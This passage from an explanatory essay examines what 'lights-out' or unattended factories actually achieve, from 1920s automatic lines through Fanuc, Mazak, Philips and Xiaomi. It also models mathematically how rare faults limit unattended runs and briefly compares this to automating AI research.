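# Lights-out factories and the human work left in fully automated production

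## What makes a factory "lights-out"?

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant, production line or shift designed to run with no one on the floor. It gets its name because robots and computer-controlled machine tools can work in the dark. An empty hall also needs little heating or air conditioning. Machine shops cut metal and plastics firms mould small parts this way, but entire lights-out factories are rare. Siemens, which sells factory software, says on its page *Lights-out factory* that the method is easy for a standard product on a fixed schedule and harder as the number of variants grows. It also says that single lights-out cells, or small groups of machines, are more common than whole plants. The US trade association AMT similarly advises most manufacturers, in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), to think of lights-out processes rather than whole plants, because automating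 an entire plant pays only at large volumes over a long period.

People use "lights-out" for at least four different claims. The weakest is that one machine runs a job with no operator beside it, though someone may well be a few steps away minding other machines. In Michigan Public's *Lights-Out Machining* (2011), John Hill, who owns a Michigan firm that makes steel moulds for plastic parts, recalls that each mould once needed one machine and one operator. By 2011, one operator programmed several machines, which carved steel almost continuously.

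An unattended night shift is a bigger claim, because everyone goes home and the machines run until morning. Richardson, in *4 Bright Ideas for Effective Lights-Out Machining*, reserves "lights-out" for this overnight running and uses "unattended or lightly attended" for the rest. Others use the terms more loosely. Power Transmission Engineering's *The Secrets to Implementing Lights Out Machining* says readers need not take "unattended" literally and recommends keeping at least one operator on at night. That may be sound advice, but it means the night shift is still staffed.

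*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines the lights-out factory as one where "no standing human presence remains on the floor". This rules out workers stationed there by day or night, but a technician can still come in to make a repair and then leave.

The strongest claim is that a firm needs nobody's work. Such a firm would go on producing if every employee and contractor stopped working, including the people who repair the machines, write the programs, buy the steel and design the next product. There is no known example. An empty factory floor is no evidence of one, because the work may have moved elsewhere. *Physical AI* reports that human work in lights-out plants generally moves to supervision, maintenance and the handling of exceptions, which are events that the automatic system was not built to handle and that stop or spoil its work. The cost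 of this human work becomes one of the main economic variables. AMT reports that the Japanese robot maker Fanuc can run production unsupervised for as long as 30 days, but this figure describes the factory floor and does not show whether the firm could do without people.

### One machining cell

Much of the confusion arises because speakers don't say where they draw the boundary of the system or how long they watch it. A single cell illustrates both choices. Focused on Machining's *How Customers Benefit from Our Lights-Out Manufacturing Capabilities* describes one in the company's own shop, a computer-controlled machining centre fed by 12 pallets. Each pallet carries a "tombstone", a four-sided block that holds the raw parts, so the cell has 48 faces of work. The machine can draw on 275 tools. Once someone has loaded and programmed it, it runs until it has no work left.

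How long that takes depends on the parts. Suppose each face needs 15 minutes of cutting. Then 48 faces give 720 minutes, or 12 hours, which covers a night. With five-minute parts the same cell stops after four hours. This period is the unattended run, the time a line produces before someone has to step in, and the supply of raw parts sets only one of its limits:

unattended run = the shortest of (time until the raw parts run out, time until the cell has no usable copy of some tool, time until a fault that the cell cannot clear)

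Adding pallets helps with the first limit but not the other two. For those, AMT lists spare tool stations, so that the program can call up a fresh cutter at set intervals; probes that check the part's position and measure it during cutting; conveyors and high-pressure coolant to carry away chips; and sensors that can stop the machine before it damages itself or produces thousands of dollars' worth of scrap. Modern Machine Shop's *Merging Advances* names chips, tools, clearances and maintenance as details that can halt production when nobody is there to catch a problem early.

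Whether this cell runs without people depends on what counts as part of it. The machine itself runs unattended for those 12 hours, but the cell needs human work if it includes the bench where an operator clamps raw parts to the tombstones and takes finished ones off. If that takes an hour and a half, the cell uses an hour and a half of human work for every 12 hours of cutting. The shop could buy a robot to do the loading, but someone would still have to look after it and fill the conveyor that feeds it. Similarly, the machine swaps its own tools during the run, but a person replaces the worn ones between runs.

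Remote monitoring makes the boundary even harder to draw. Corey Greenwald runs Hard Milling Solutions, a lights-out machine shop in Romeo, Michigan, where the last worker switches off the lights and leaves at half past five. Greenwald told Michigan Public about a Sunday on the beach at Lake Michigan when an e-mail arrived saying that a machine had stopped. From there Greenwald can look at the machine through a camera, log in to it, diagnose the fault, and recalculate and reload the program, but somebody has to go in to press start before cutting can resume. The shop was therefore using a person's labour that Sunday afternoon even though its floor was empty.

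The period of observation changes the answer as much as the boundary does. Assume the same 12-hour loads and a cell that works around the clock:

| Period | What people must do to keep the cell producing |
|---|---|
| An hour | Nothing, if the pallets are full |
| A night | Perhaps nothing, though someone must be on call for an alarm |
| A month | Refill the pallets about 60 times, replace worn tools, clear out chips, service the machine and repair what breaks |
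| A product generation | All of the above, plus design the new part, write and test its program, build new fixtures and perhaps replace the machine |

Plenty of useful automation falls in the top half of this table. Jeff Estes, who directs a manufacturing group founded by the machine builder Okuma, says in Modern Machine Shop's *Incremental Automation* that many shops want to run lights-out for just a few hours a day. A firm can also make a strong claim true by choosing the period it covers. According to AMT, Makuta Micro Molding, a US maker of tiny plastic parts, says it needs people only to set up the machines for each production run. By that account, it needs nobody during a run but still needs people repeatedly over a year.

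A claim that a factory "runs without people" has a definite meaning only with a stated boundary and period. Residual human work is the work people still do outside that boundary or period, on site or elsewhere, after production has been automated. *Physical AI* treats a lights-out plant's boundary as an explicit design decision, in which engineers decide how materials, information and people enter and leave.

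### Direct and indirect labour

Accountants have long distinguished direct labour, which makes the product, from indirect labour, which maintains, supplies, programs and supervises. A lathe operator or a welder on the line is direct labour. Automation is mostly meant to replace direct labour, so a plant can eliminate it and still have a substantial payroll. AMT expects lights-out plants to keep people who manage the facility, plan production and program equipment, and thinks these plants will very likely have to hire more skilled workers as output rises.

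American oil refineries went through an early version of this shift. David Noble's history of industrial automation, *Forces of Production* (1984), gives official employment figures for the years when refiners brought in computer control. The number of production workers fell from 113,800 in 1947 to 81,900 in 1964, while total employment fell from 145,800 to 113,900. The difference, made up of technical, supervisory and clerical staff, was 32,000 in both years, after a rise to about 41,000 in 1957. Production workers therefore accounted for the whole net loss. That category included maintenance trades such as pipefitters and machinists as well as direct labour, so the figures also show that indirect work can shrink, though it did not disappear.

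The 1960s encyclopedia article *Automation* found that production workers were a falling share of the workforce in most industries, and attributed part of the fall to arithmetic. When a factory needs fewer people on the floor, office staff become a larger share of the total even if none are hired. A rising share of indirect labour is therefore good evidence that automation removes these jobs more slowly than production jobs, but only weak evidence that it creates them.

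### The automatic factory, from the 1920s to the 1980s

The ambition is much older than the phrase "lights-out". In the early 1920s, Morris Motors in Britain built a 181-foot line that machined engine blocks at 53 linked stations, and contemporary reports called it an automatic factory. Hamilton (1997), in a doctoral thesis on British automation, notes that the line still needed 21 men and that Morris later split it in two because the complete system was too complicated to keep running. A. O. Smith's car-frame plant in Milwaukee, from about the same period, made 10,000 frames a day with 75 men, and Time magazine called it the first "pushbutton" factory.

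These were mechanical sequences that could do little to correct themselves. Feedback control added that ability. A sensor measures a result, a controller compares it with the target, and a motor or valve reduces the difference. Feedback spread first in refineries and chemical works, where the product flows through pipes and needs no handling. The Second World War then gave many engineers experience building such controls for guns, radar and synthetic rubber production.

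Two of them, the instrument inventor Eric Leaver and the physicist and writer J. J. Brown, made the best-known case for applying the method to ordinary manufacturing. Both had worked on radar in Canada. Their article "Machines Without Men" appeared in the business magazine *Fortune* in November 1946. According to Noble, they proposed a factory made of three kinds of unit: devices that gather, store and process information; controllers that turn the results into commands and check how the machines respond; and the manufacturing equipment itself, including "hand-arm machines", or industrial robots. An engineer would draw the part and list the operations, and a computer would direct everything after that, from cutting to inspection, assembly and packaging. In 1947, Leaver's company patented a machine-tool control based on recorded operations, according to Secoy, in *Leaver, Eric William (1915-)*.

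Leaver and Brown wanted a shop floor "barren of men", but the firm would still employ people. Managers would decide what to make and how much, an engineering and technical staff would carry out those decisions, and a few skilled technicians would sit at control panels. When something went wrong, the machines would ring an alarm bell in the control room, so someone would have to be there to hear it.

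Practice lagged well behind. In 1947 the British engineer John Sargrove built a machine that produced a radio circuit board every 40 seconds. Hamilton considers it the first system that arguably deserved to be called an automatic factory, but it failed commercially. Two years later a new pipe mill began production in Lorain, Ohio, and the sociologist Charles Walker interviewed its crews over three years for his book *Toward the Automatic Factory* (1957). *Has the Machine Outstripped Us?* (Chester, 1958), a review of the book in a socialist journal, reports that nine men made four times as much pipe as 25 had before. The encyclopedia article puts the old crew at 20. By either figure, the labour needed per pipe fell by about nine-tenths.

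The nine remaining workers no longer worked on the pipe directly. They stood at strategic points and watched for hitches and breakdowns, which caused nervous fatigue rather than the physical tiredness of work in the old mill. Chester therefore called the mill semi-automatic. It needed nine-tenths less labour per pipe but was still far from running alone, because the machinery could not do the remaining work itself.

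According to the encyclopedia article, few processes by the mid-1960s ran from raw material to stacked product without human intervention. Computer-controlled machine tools also sold far more slowly than forecast in the 1950s, as Hamilton shows for Britain. Once computers became cheaper, engineers linked machine tools by automatic transport under common computer control. The resulting flexible manufacturing systems could automatically make many different parts without being rebuilt, as Leaver and Brown had wanted. In the 1980s, "lights-out" became the slogan for this kind of production, and Fanuc was its most famous example.

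### The same question in an AI lab

AI R&D is the work of producing better AI models. It includes the ideas, code, data, training runs and evaluations, and the decisions between them. Much of this work happens on computers, so an AI model can do parts of it as an agent, using tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. A "fully automated AI lab" would produce its next model with no human work.

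Like "lights-out", that phrase is clear only if we specify whose work counts and over what period. An agent that runs experiments overnight resembles the machining cell with full pallets. Whether the lab runs without people depends on whether we count those who chose the question, approved the training run and keep the computers working, and on whether the period is one night or the whole development of a model. Laboratories that automate physical experiments already divide the work between machines and people. *Physical AI* reports that in deployed systems people still set the objectives, rank the hypotheses and decide which evidence to accept.

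The comparison is imperfect because an AI lab's product is the next design, whereas a car plant produces cars and can count as automated even if people do the design work.

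## How much have factories from Fanuc to Xiaomi run without people?

The best-documented lights-out plants have cut metal without people for a night or a weekend at a time. Workers came in by day to load the machines, assemble the product and repair whatever had stopped. The claims of 30 days without people at Fanuc and an automated phone factory at Xiaomi are much bigger, and the evidence for both is thinner.

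### Fanuc's night shift in the 1980s

Before Fanuc built an unmanned factory, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study of one from 1973 to 1976 (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The proposed factory would have made about 2,000 different parts around the clock, but it would still have needed a crew of ten, in place of about 750 workers.

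Fanuc, then called Fujitsu Fanuc, opened its robot and machine tool factory near Lake Yamanaka, at the foot of Mount Fuji, around the turn of 1981. The fullest account from those years is a documentary by the Japanese broadcaster NHK, which The MacNeil/Lehrer Report aired in the United States in November 1982 as *Robots in Japan*. The plant had 29 computer-controlled machine tools. At night, with only a watchman present, automatic equipment fetched 500-kilogram blocks of iron from a store, a driverless vehicle carried them to the right machine, and the machine cut and drilled them, changing its own tools. During the day, 100 people worked there. NHK says a normal factory of that size would need 500.

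The film does not list the jobs of those 100 people. Seiuemon Inaba, who ran Fanuc, gave the plant about 65 marks out of 100, barely a pass, because nobody had yet perfected robots that could assemble machines. During the day, therefore, people presumably assembled much of what the machines had cut overnight. Inaba expected robots to manage simple assembly within five years and complex assembly within ten, so he hoped to see "perfectly unmanned factories" in the 1990s.

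Reports from the time disagree about output. Cooper's *Brother Robot*, a newspaper feature from May 1981, put it at 350 robots a month, while NHK reported a plan for 50 robots and 200 machine tools a month. NHK's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The planned output was worth $6.8 million a month, or about $82 million a year, and output per worker was reportedly more than $450,000 a year. If it was only slightly more, 100 workers would have produced about $45 million, so either the plant was making little more than half of its planned output or it employed about 180 people.

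Cooper also quotes a Fanuc spokesman as saying that people were there for eight hours a day and that one employee watched the machines on video the rest of the time. The spokesman said Fanuc had already developed a robot to replace that employee, and that the robot would switch off the whole plant in case of trouble. Six years later, Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987) still describes a single human controller at a TV screen supervising the night-time machining.

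Fortune also reported that the whole Fuji complex had 1,700 staff. It had just over 400 robots, which according to Inaba slightly outnumbered the production workers. So nearly 400 people still worked in production, at a company that had automated its own plants perhaps further than any other. The other 1,300 or so staff were research engineers, administrators and salesmen.

By then robots were doing some of the assembly as well. Fortune calls Fanuc's electric motor plant "fully automated" but reports that it had 70 workers and 130 robots. It made 18,000 motors a month with a tenth of the workers a conventional plant would need. Fanuc's engineers first had to redesign the motors with far fewer parts. They also cut a motor controller from 1,070 parts to 573 and eliminated all its cables. Robots then assembled it in six minutes, down from 90.

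Freitas and Merkle repeat a secondhand claim that the original robot factory lost money, closed, and reopened in a new form in April 1998. They give no date for the closure. Fortune found the Fuji complex still machining at night in 1987, so if the plant did close, it was probably after that.

### Yamazaki's unmanned nights

Yamazaki, the machine-tool maker better known abroad as Mazak, made a stronger claim than Fanuc about its plant at Oguchi, which produced machine tools and lathes. In *Japan builds factory with no workers*, a November 1981 report for The Times of London, Hazelhurst quotes the firm's managers as saying that 12 men, four of them computer technicians, ran the plant over two shifts, where a conventional factory would need 250 workers per shift. At midnight everyone went home, and the plant ran for eight hours "without a person on the premises". If something broke, the computers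 directed the robots to fix it, and shut down the line if the robots could not.

Time's *Brave new world at the factory* opens at midnight in what appears to be the same plant, where machines are milling eight-ton castings in the dark and a night watchman is walking around with a flashlight. The watchman adds little to the cost of a lathe, but the firm's marketing manager had not acknowledged him. The managers were also trying to sell foreign industrialists an unmanned factory for about $20 million, and a delegation that included General Motors and General Electric was looking over the plant at the time.

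Mazak then built a similar plant in Florence, Kentucky. Breskin reports in *Industrial Robots* that the plant opened with a plan for six workers a shift and unmanned nights by the end of the year. By December 1985, the machine shop was running unattended from midnight to 8 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times article *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*. Fenton Kohler, the vice-president in charge, said that a machine with a fault tried to correct it automatically and, if that failed, shut down until morning. A machine could therefore run unattended for at most eight hours, and Kohler did not say how often one ran the full eight. People still did the intricate jobs, and the company wanted more technicians.

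### Where the "30 days" comes from

The 30-day figure that AMT repeats appeared in June 2003 in "Fade to Black", an article by Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield in the magazine Business 2.0. They reported that Fanuc's robots were building other robots at about 50 per 24-hour shift and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Gary Zywiol, a Fanuc vice-president, told them that the company turned off the heat and air conditioning as well as the lights.

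Trade writers have repeated these numbers ever since. RCR Wireless attributes the 30-day figure to the 2003 article. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) gives both figures as "one estimate". Industrial Automation India still gave the 30-day figure in January 2026, right after an answer saying that people are essential for preventive maintenance, programming and supervision.

For years, Fanuc had been working up to 30 days of unattended production. *Introduction to FANUC CELL 60 and its application* (Lee, Ono and Lee, 1993) presents a case study of 72 hours of unmanned machining. Freitas and Merkle record that Fanuc announced a 72-hour robot cell in June 2002 and a seven-day system in March 2003. Three months later, the published figure was 30 days. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes a "720 h unattended continuous manufacturing system" at Fanuc, which is exactly 30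 days. The claim therefore seems to refer to how long Fanuc designed a real system to run.

Kusuda complains that earlier reports credited the robots and left out the material handling, which Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric had devised. The complaint makes sense because a cell that holds 12 hours of work would need 60 loads to run for 30 days, and something has to store those parts and bring them to the machine in the right order.

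The most useful evidence on whether such a system regularly ran for a month comes from a factory that tried. *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) describes a lathe with a Fanuc robot loader at Mazak's own plant in Britain. After more than a year of operation, 720 hours was still the target. Dave Simkin, the machining manager, said the figure "runs off the lips quite easily" until one understands everything that has to keep working for that long. He listed the cutting fluid, the spare tools and the chuck jaws, which grip the part and have to match its diameter. Mazak had also altered some castings so that the robot would not need to turn them the right way round. The "unmanned" cell had an operator nearby for 16 hours out of 24, because a second lathe needed loading by hand on both day shifts. The article is promotional and ends with a Fanuc sales address, which makes its admission that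 720 hours was still a target more believable.

The 2003 claim's figure of 50 robots a day is out of date for the company. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, put output at about 8,000 robots a month, or roughly 270 a day, in *FANUC produces 750,000th robot*.

Visitors' accounts confirm that some of Fanuc's halls are nearly empty. BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek article saying that a visitor might see four people on a floor the size of a football field. Tilley's article for the consultancy McKinsey, *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future*, reports a "staff of only four workers per shift" at one Fanuc plant. That is a much stronger claim than four people in view on one floor, though Tilley may have had a separate source. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes touring one of the complex's 20 factories with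 a busload of customers. They spotted a single worker far down a row of machines, apparently cleaning or lubricating them, and the whole group turned to stare.

Fanuc's current descriptions of its factories are more modest than popular accounts. Fanuc's *Factories* mentions "long hours of continuous unmanned machining", but it doesn't give the number of hours and covers only machining. Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant for robot parts that opened in 2018 and has 13 systems of cells, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots. When a camera fails to find a part, the cell tries again instead of stopping. Fanuc says that visual inspection and the inspection of screws remain hard to automate. It also monitors temperature and humidity there to protect workers from heatstroke, so this is not a plant where the air conditioning is off because nobody is there.

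Fanuc brought all its motor-part machining together in June 2024 at a newer plant, the *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory*, where it automated everything from the supply of material to shipping. It also automated chuck-jaw changes and the supply of cutting fluid, two of the three things on Simkin's 2008 list. This is progress towards longer runs, but Fanuc still improved the ventilation to make the air safe for people. Fanuc says that elsewhere robots carry out every step in building its servo amplifiers, the units that power its motors, while people assemble spindles alongside collaborative robots at its machine-tool factory in Tsukuba.

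### Philips: nine workers or several dozen?

The best-known case of lights-out assembly is the Philips electric shaver factory in Drachten, the Netherlands. It is usually described as having 128 robots and only nine people, who check quality at the end of the line. Tilley calls them "the nine production workers".

When John Markoff of the New York Times visited the factory in the summer of 2012, it did have 128 robot arms, in glass cages along a line more than 100 yards long. They bent wires, set spindles into tiny holes and snapped plastic parts together. But it also had "several dozen workers per shift", about a tenth as many as the Philips shaver plant in Zhuhai, China (Markoff, 2012, *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*). With three shifts a day, that is roughly a hundred people or more.

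Both numbers could be true. Nine may be the number of people who inspect finished shavers, and several dozen the number in the whole factory during a shift, including those who supervise the robots. Writers who give the figure of nine usually cite a November 2012 conference session that also bears Markoff's name, so the two figures may never have been competing counts. The larger figure is the better measure of how many people the plant needs.

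The Drachten robots ran continuously but not unattended, working three shifts a day, 365 days a year, with people present on each shift. Assembly, a trade magazine, reports that the line's cameras and flexible feeders let it handle a new part without new hardware, though staff had to spend a few minutes teaching it the part. By 2017 the robot count had risen to 200, according to AutomatykaOnline's *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers*, which reproduces a supplier's press release.

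### Xiaomi, ASE and the Chinese dark factories

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, launched its smartphone factory in Beijing's Changping district in 2024. Its 11 fully automated lines can reportedly make 10 million phones a year in a building of about 860,000 square feet. If the factory ran nonstop, that would be about one phone every three seconds, or one every 35 seconds from each line. In February 2026, the technology site BGR ran a headline crediting the plant with a phone every second "without people", but that rate would produce more than 31 million phones a year, about three times the stated capacity.

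If Xiaomi's lines run without people, the plant has gone well beyond Fanuc's night shift, because making a phone is mostly assembly. That may be possible, since Binne Visser, who managed the Drachten line, told Markoff that the shavers were more complex to make than smartphones. But Visser's line had several dozen people around it on every shift, and Xiaomi's claim doesn't include the number of staff who repair the lines or set them up for the next model.

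ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips for other firms, says it has 56 lights-out factories. This kind of work has been automated for decades. The 1982 NHK film includes a Japanese chip plant where about 900 women had assembled transistors by hand around 1970. By the time of the film, machines attached the gold wires to each chip, and in one room a single worker watched eight of them, around the clock in three shifts. A modern packaging hall could plausibly need far fewer people than that. But ASE's total depends on what the company counts as a factory, and it doesn't show how many people work in them or how long they run unattended.

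Chinese state media have published accounts of visits to dark factories in other industries. In September 2026, People's Daily Online's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026) carried a report by the news agency Xinhua from Shenyang Machine Tool. At ten at night, hardly anyone was visible. Driverless vehicles brought parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms clamped them in place. A section head said that one worker used to look after one or two machines at most, loading them by hand, and that productivity had since risen by 50 per cent. The report does not give the current number of machines per worker or the size of the plant's workforce. It does mention software that raises the alarm when someone smokes in a restricted area, which suggests that people are still present.

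The same article describes an ore-processing plant owned by the steel group Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean around two large ball mills, which grind the ore, and employees control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. *Working Without Workers*, a 2002 article in The Wall Street Journal, describes a similar arrangement at the American gas producer Air Products. An operator at home watched over several small gas plants. If one stopped, the operator tried to restart it by telephone line, and drove there if that failed.

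People's Daily Online reports that China has more than 56,000 basic-level "smart factories", about 9,000 advanced ones, 500 excellent ones and 15 at the top level. These grades measure the use of digital technology, so the totals don't show how many of the factories run without people.

### The cases side by side

| Plant | What ran without people | Unattended run | People who remained | Who says so |
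|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc, Fuji, 1981–82 | Machining of robot and machine-tool parts | A night | 100 by day, one at night | The MacNeil/Lehrer Report; a company spokesman in Cooper |
| Fanuc motor plant, 1987 | Much of motor assembly | None stated | 70, with 130 robots | Fortune |
| Yamazaki, Oguchi, 1981 | Machining | Up to 8 hours | 12 over two shifts, plus a night watchman | Managers in Hazelhurst; Time for the watchman |
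| Mazak, Kentucky, 1985 | Machining | Up to 8 hours | Six a shift planned, none at night | Breskin; a vice-president in the Los Angeles Times |
| Fanuc, 2003 | Robots building robots | Up to 30 days | None stated | The Business 2.0 article |
| Mazak, Britain, 2008 | Turning of castings | Target of 30 days | One operator nearby on each of two shifts | *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* |
| Philips, Drachten, 2012 | Most of shaver assembly | None; staffed on every shift | Several dozen a shift | Markoff, on site |
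| Xiaomi, Changping, since 2024 | Phone production on 11 lines | None stated | None stated | The company |
| ASE, 56 factories | Chip packaging and testing | None stated | None stated | The company |
| Shenyang Machine Tool, 2026 | Machining and transport | "24-hour" operation, no run stated | Hardly anyone in sight at 10 p.m. | Xinhua, in People's Daily Online |
| Ansteel ore plant, 2026 | Grinding, inspection and cleaning | None stated | Operators 2 km away, number not given | Xinhua, in People's Daily Online |

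### What the working cases have in common

Most of the unattended runs with a stated length are in machining, but moulding and stamping can also run without people. The Wall Street Journal visited ABA-PGT, a Connecticut firm where 14 moulding machines made plastic gears overnight and dropped them into boxes for workers to collect in the morning. Its president had first tried this in 1974 but soon gave up, because the machines then could not stay precise for hours on their own. In all these processes a machine holds one piece of material and changes its shape, whereas assembly brings together many pieces, each of which can arrive crooked or get stuck. Yamafuji, who investigated seven plants, names trouble with parts feeding as one of the most serious and frequent causes of short stoppages on automatic assembly lines. Somebody has to clear these stoppages, and the next section calculates how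 quickly such small faults add up.

Assembly's *Lights Out Automation* says the technology for a plant without people often exists but the business case doesn't, especially in assembly. In the 1980s, IBM's managers imagined that nobody would be needed to put together products such as computer printers, but removing "the last person" cost "a ton of money", Steve Ward of IBM told the Wall Street Journal. The company got more from spending the money elsewhere, for instance on products that were easier to assemble. Some simple electronic goods are exceptions. Freitas and Merkle describe an IBM keyboard factory in Texas where no human hand touched the product, though a few engineers and technicians stayed on site to support the machines.

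In several of the successful cases, engineers also changed the product to suit the robots, as Fanuc did with its motors and controllers and Mazak did with its castings. This favours firms that design what they make, because a contract manufacturer working from someone else's drawing has much less freedom to make changes such as removing cables.

A narrow range of products helps, though perhaps less than people often suppose. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that the convincing results cluster in high-volume work with little variety, because unplanned variation requires judgement, which automated cells handle poorly. But some shops can make many different products unattended, as long as a person has already made each job work. Fabco-Air, a Florida maker of pneumatic parts, produces a wide variety in small numbers, and Machine Design reports that it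 had been running lathes unattended through nights and whole weekends for 18 years. Its staff set up and test each job during the day shift. If a machine stops after they leave, the operator is alerted by phone and decides whether to drive in. Okuma, a Japanese machine-tool builder, divides the work similarly at a plant that can run unmanned for up to 72 hours. Seisanzai Japan reports that people machine small batches there by day and robots machine medium-sized ones at night.

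Even firms that have mastered lights-out production may make little of their output that way. In 2002, Evans Findings, a metal-stamping company in Rhode Island with 49 workers, ran one shift a day with no people, but lights-out work accounted for only about 5 per cent of its products.

Almost every number here came from a company, and several of those companies were selling the equipment. Fanuc sells robots and controls, Yamazaki was selling entire unmanned factories, and Shenyang Machine Tool makes machine tools. Film crews and reporters did see machines working in the dark at Fanuc and Yamazaki, and there is little reason to doubt the claims of eight-hour night runs. But outside checks have tended to weaken the stronger claims. Yamazaki's supposedly empty plant had a watchman, and Drachten had several dozen people rather than nine. A plant with a Fanuc loader was still working towards 30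 days two years after the equipment reached the European market. Xiaomi's and ASE's claims rest on the companies' word. Testing them would mostly require knowing how many people enter the building on each shift and how long the lines run before one of those people has to step in.

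## Why do rare faults limit how long a factory can run unattended?

A factory full of reliable machines can still stop every day, because each machine adds a small chance of a fault. When every part must pass through N stations in series, a fault at any station stops the whole line. If each station runs for an average of M hours between faults (its mean time between failures), and faults occur randomly and independently, the line stops every M/N hours on average. A station that averages 1,000 hours between faults runs for about six weeks at a time, but a line of 100 such stations stops about every 10 hours.

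The chance of a clean run follows from the same numbers. If a station is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its five-hundredth, it gets through t hours with probability exp(−t/M), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The line gets through only if all N stations do, so the N probabilities multiply:

probability of running t hours untouched = exp(−Nt/M)

Nt/M is the expected number of faults in t hours. For the 100-station line, it is 0.8 in an eight-hour night, which gives a 45 per cent chance that the line will still be running in the morning. Over 30 days it is 72, so a month without a fault would practically never happen.

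Some faults don't need a person, though. A gripper that misses a part can try again, and a machine with a broken drill can switch to a spare. Let c be the self-recovery share, the fraction of faults that the line clears without a person. Only the remaining 1 − c of the faults end the unattended run, so:

probability that nobody has to step in for t hours = exp(−Nt(1 − c)/M)

With M at 1,000 hours throughout, the results are:

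| Stations | Self-recovery share | Average time between calls for a person | Eight-hour night succeeds | 30-day run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 hours | 45% | Practically never |
| 100 | 99% | 1,000 hours | 99% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 hour | 0.03% | Practically never |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100 hours | 92% | Under 0.1% |

Clearing 99 per cent of faults automatically extends the unattended run as much as making every station 100 times more reliable, which would mean one fault per station in more than 11 years. The smaller line still has only an even chance of lasting a month, because a month is as long as 90 eight-hour nights. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting the month, it would have to clear about 99.85 per cent of its faults automatically, and the 1,000-station line about 99.985 per cent.

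A good record of unattended nights is weak evidence that a factory can run unattended every night for a month. According to *Physical AI*, 20 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 14 per cent. A factory with 20 successful nights might therefore fail one night in seven, and at that rate it would have about a 1 per cent chance of getting through 30 nights in a row.

### What stops a line

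Most of these faults are mundane. A part arrives crooked in a feeder and the parts behind it pile up. A drill wears until its holes come out too small, or it snaps. A casting is slightly too large for the clamp. Coolant covers a sensor, and the controller registers a part as missing when it is there. *Physical AI* describes similar trouble with a robot that handles laboratory vials. A cap slips once the robot's fingers have warmed up, or a restart repeats a transfer the robot already completed. Extra sensors don't always help, since several readings based on the same wrong calibration can match and all be wrong.

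In *Failure rate distributions for flexible manufacturing systems*, Vineyard and colleagues (1999) recorded every failure of one American system over five months and sorted the failures into mechanical, electrical, electronic, hydraulic, human and software. Mechanical parts often wear gradually, so a technician can replace them before the night shift, whereas electronic parts often fail without warning. Human failures were the hardest to identify. The company repaired parts only after they broke, so a better-maintained system would probably fail less often.

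In *Micro downtime*, Zennaro, Battini and colleagues (2018) studied the least efficient bottling line at the Italian drinks company San Benedetto and found that stops of under 15 minutes accounted for 57 per cent of its inefficiency. No single remedy would have removed these stops, and the most attractive investment the researchers found would have recovered 1.44 per cent of overall equipment effectiveness, a standard index of line performance. San Benedetto had production staff on hand to restart the machines, but at an unattended plant, a stop that someone could clear in two minutes can last until staff arrive in the morning.

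Real production lines can stop as often as the worked example assumes. *Quantitative analysis for peach production line management* puts the mean time to failure of an automated peach line at about 650 minutes, or just under 11 hours. Factory records may also understate how often machines stop. Quality Magazine reports that operators come to regard brief interruptions as normal, call them resets or nuisance stops, and record them inconsistently unless the plant collects the data automatically. A manager who relies on such records will overestimate M and may discover the true figure only once the line is running unattended at night.

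### How many faults can a line clear by itself?

A machine must detect a fault before it can fix it, so the share of faults it clears by itself is the probability of detecting a fault multiplied by the probability of fixing a detected one. *Physical AI* gives the example of a 50-step task in which each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, so the whole task succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. If the system detects 90 per cent of its failures and its one recovery attempt works in 80 per cent of those cases, the task's success rate rises to 76 per cent. Making every step 99 per cent reliable, with no recovery, raises it to only 61 per cent.

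Those detection and recovery rates amount to a self-recovery share of 72 per cent. On the 100-station line, that would raise the chance of getting through a night without human help from 45 to 80 per cent, but a 30-day run would still have almost no chance of success. A share of 99 per cent requires both detection and recovery to work more than 99 per cent of the time. The formula also leaves out the scrap produced when the line keeps running after a missed fault.

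Recent robots try to recover from faults on their own. The system in *Recova* (2026) checks camera images every 10 seconds to see whether the robot needs correcting, and allows up to 50 seconds for each recovery attempt. If people have to intervene in the same task twice in a row, the software requests a new demonstration. Engineers can add newly learned recoveries to the robot's repertoire, so the share of faults it handles by itself can grow over time, but people still have to demonstrate some of what it learns.

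Researchers have also begun to measure how long robots go without help. *Habilis-β* (2026) runs a robot continuously on one task, typically for an hour, and counts an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. An hour is a much harder test than a few selected attempts, but it is only an eighth of a night shift. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) reports a test with 51 minutes of robot time. With the better of two retry rules, the robot needed about one intervention every six minutes (0.14 per success, at 1.2 successes a minute). That robot was practising a skill, so a production robot ought to do far better.

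Figure AI tested its Figure 02 humanoid robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The company reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that the robots worked ten-hour shifts and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. According to heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, the targets were to place more than 99 per cent of parts correctly in each shift and to need no human intervention. At about 72 parts an hour, a 99 per cent placement rate still allows about seven misplaced parts per shift, and the robot or the surrounding equipment would have to deal with them to meet the second target. The robots had few hardware failures, but their forearm electronics proved vulnerable to heat, and the company redesigned how the main computer controls the wrist.

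### Buffers, spares and parallel machines

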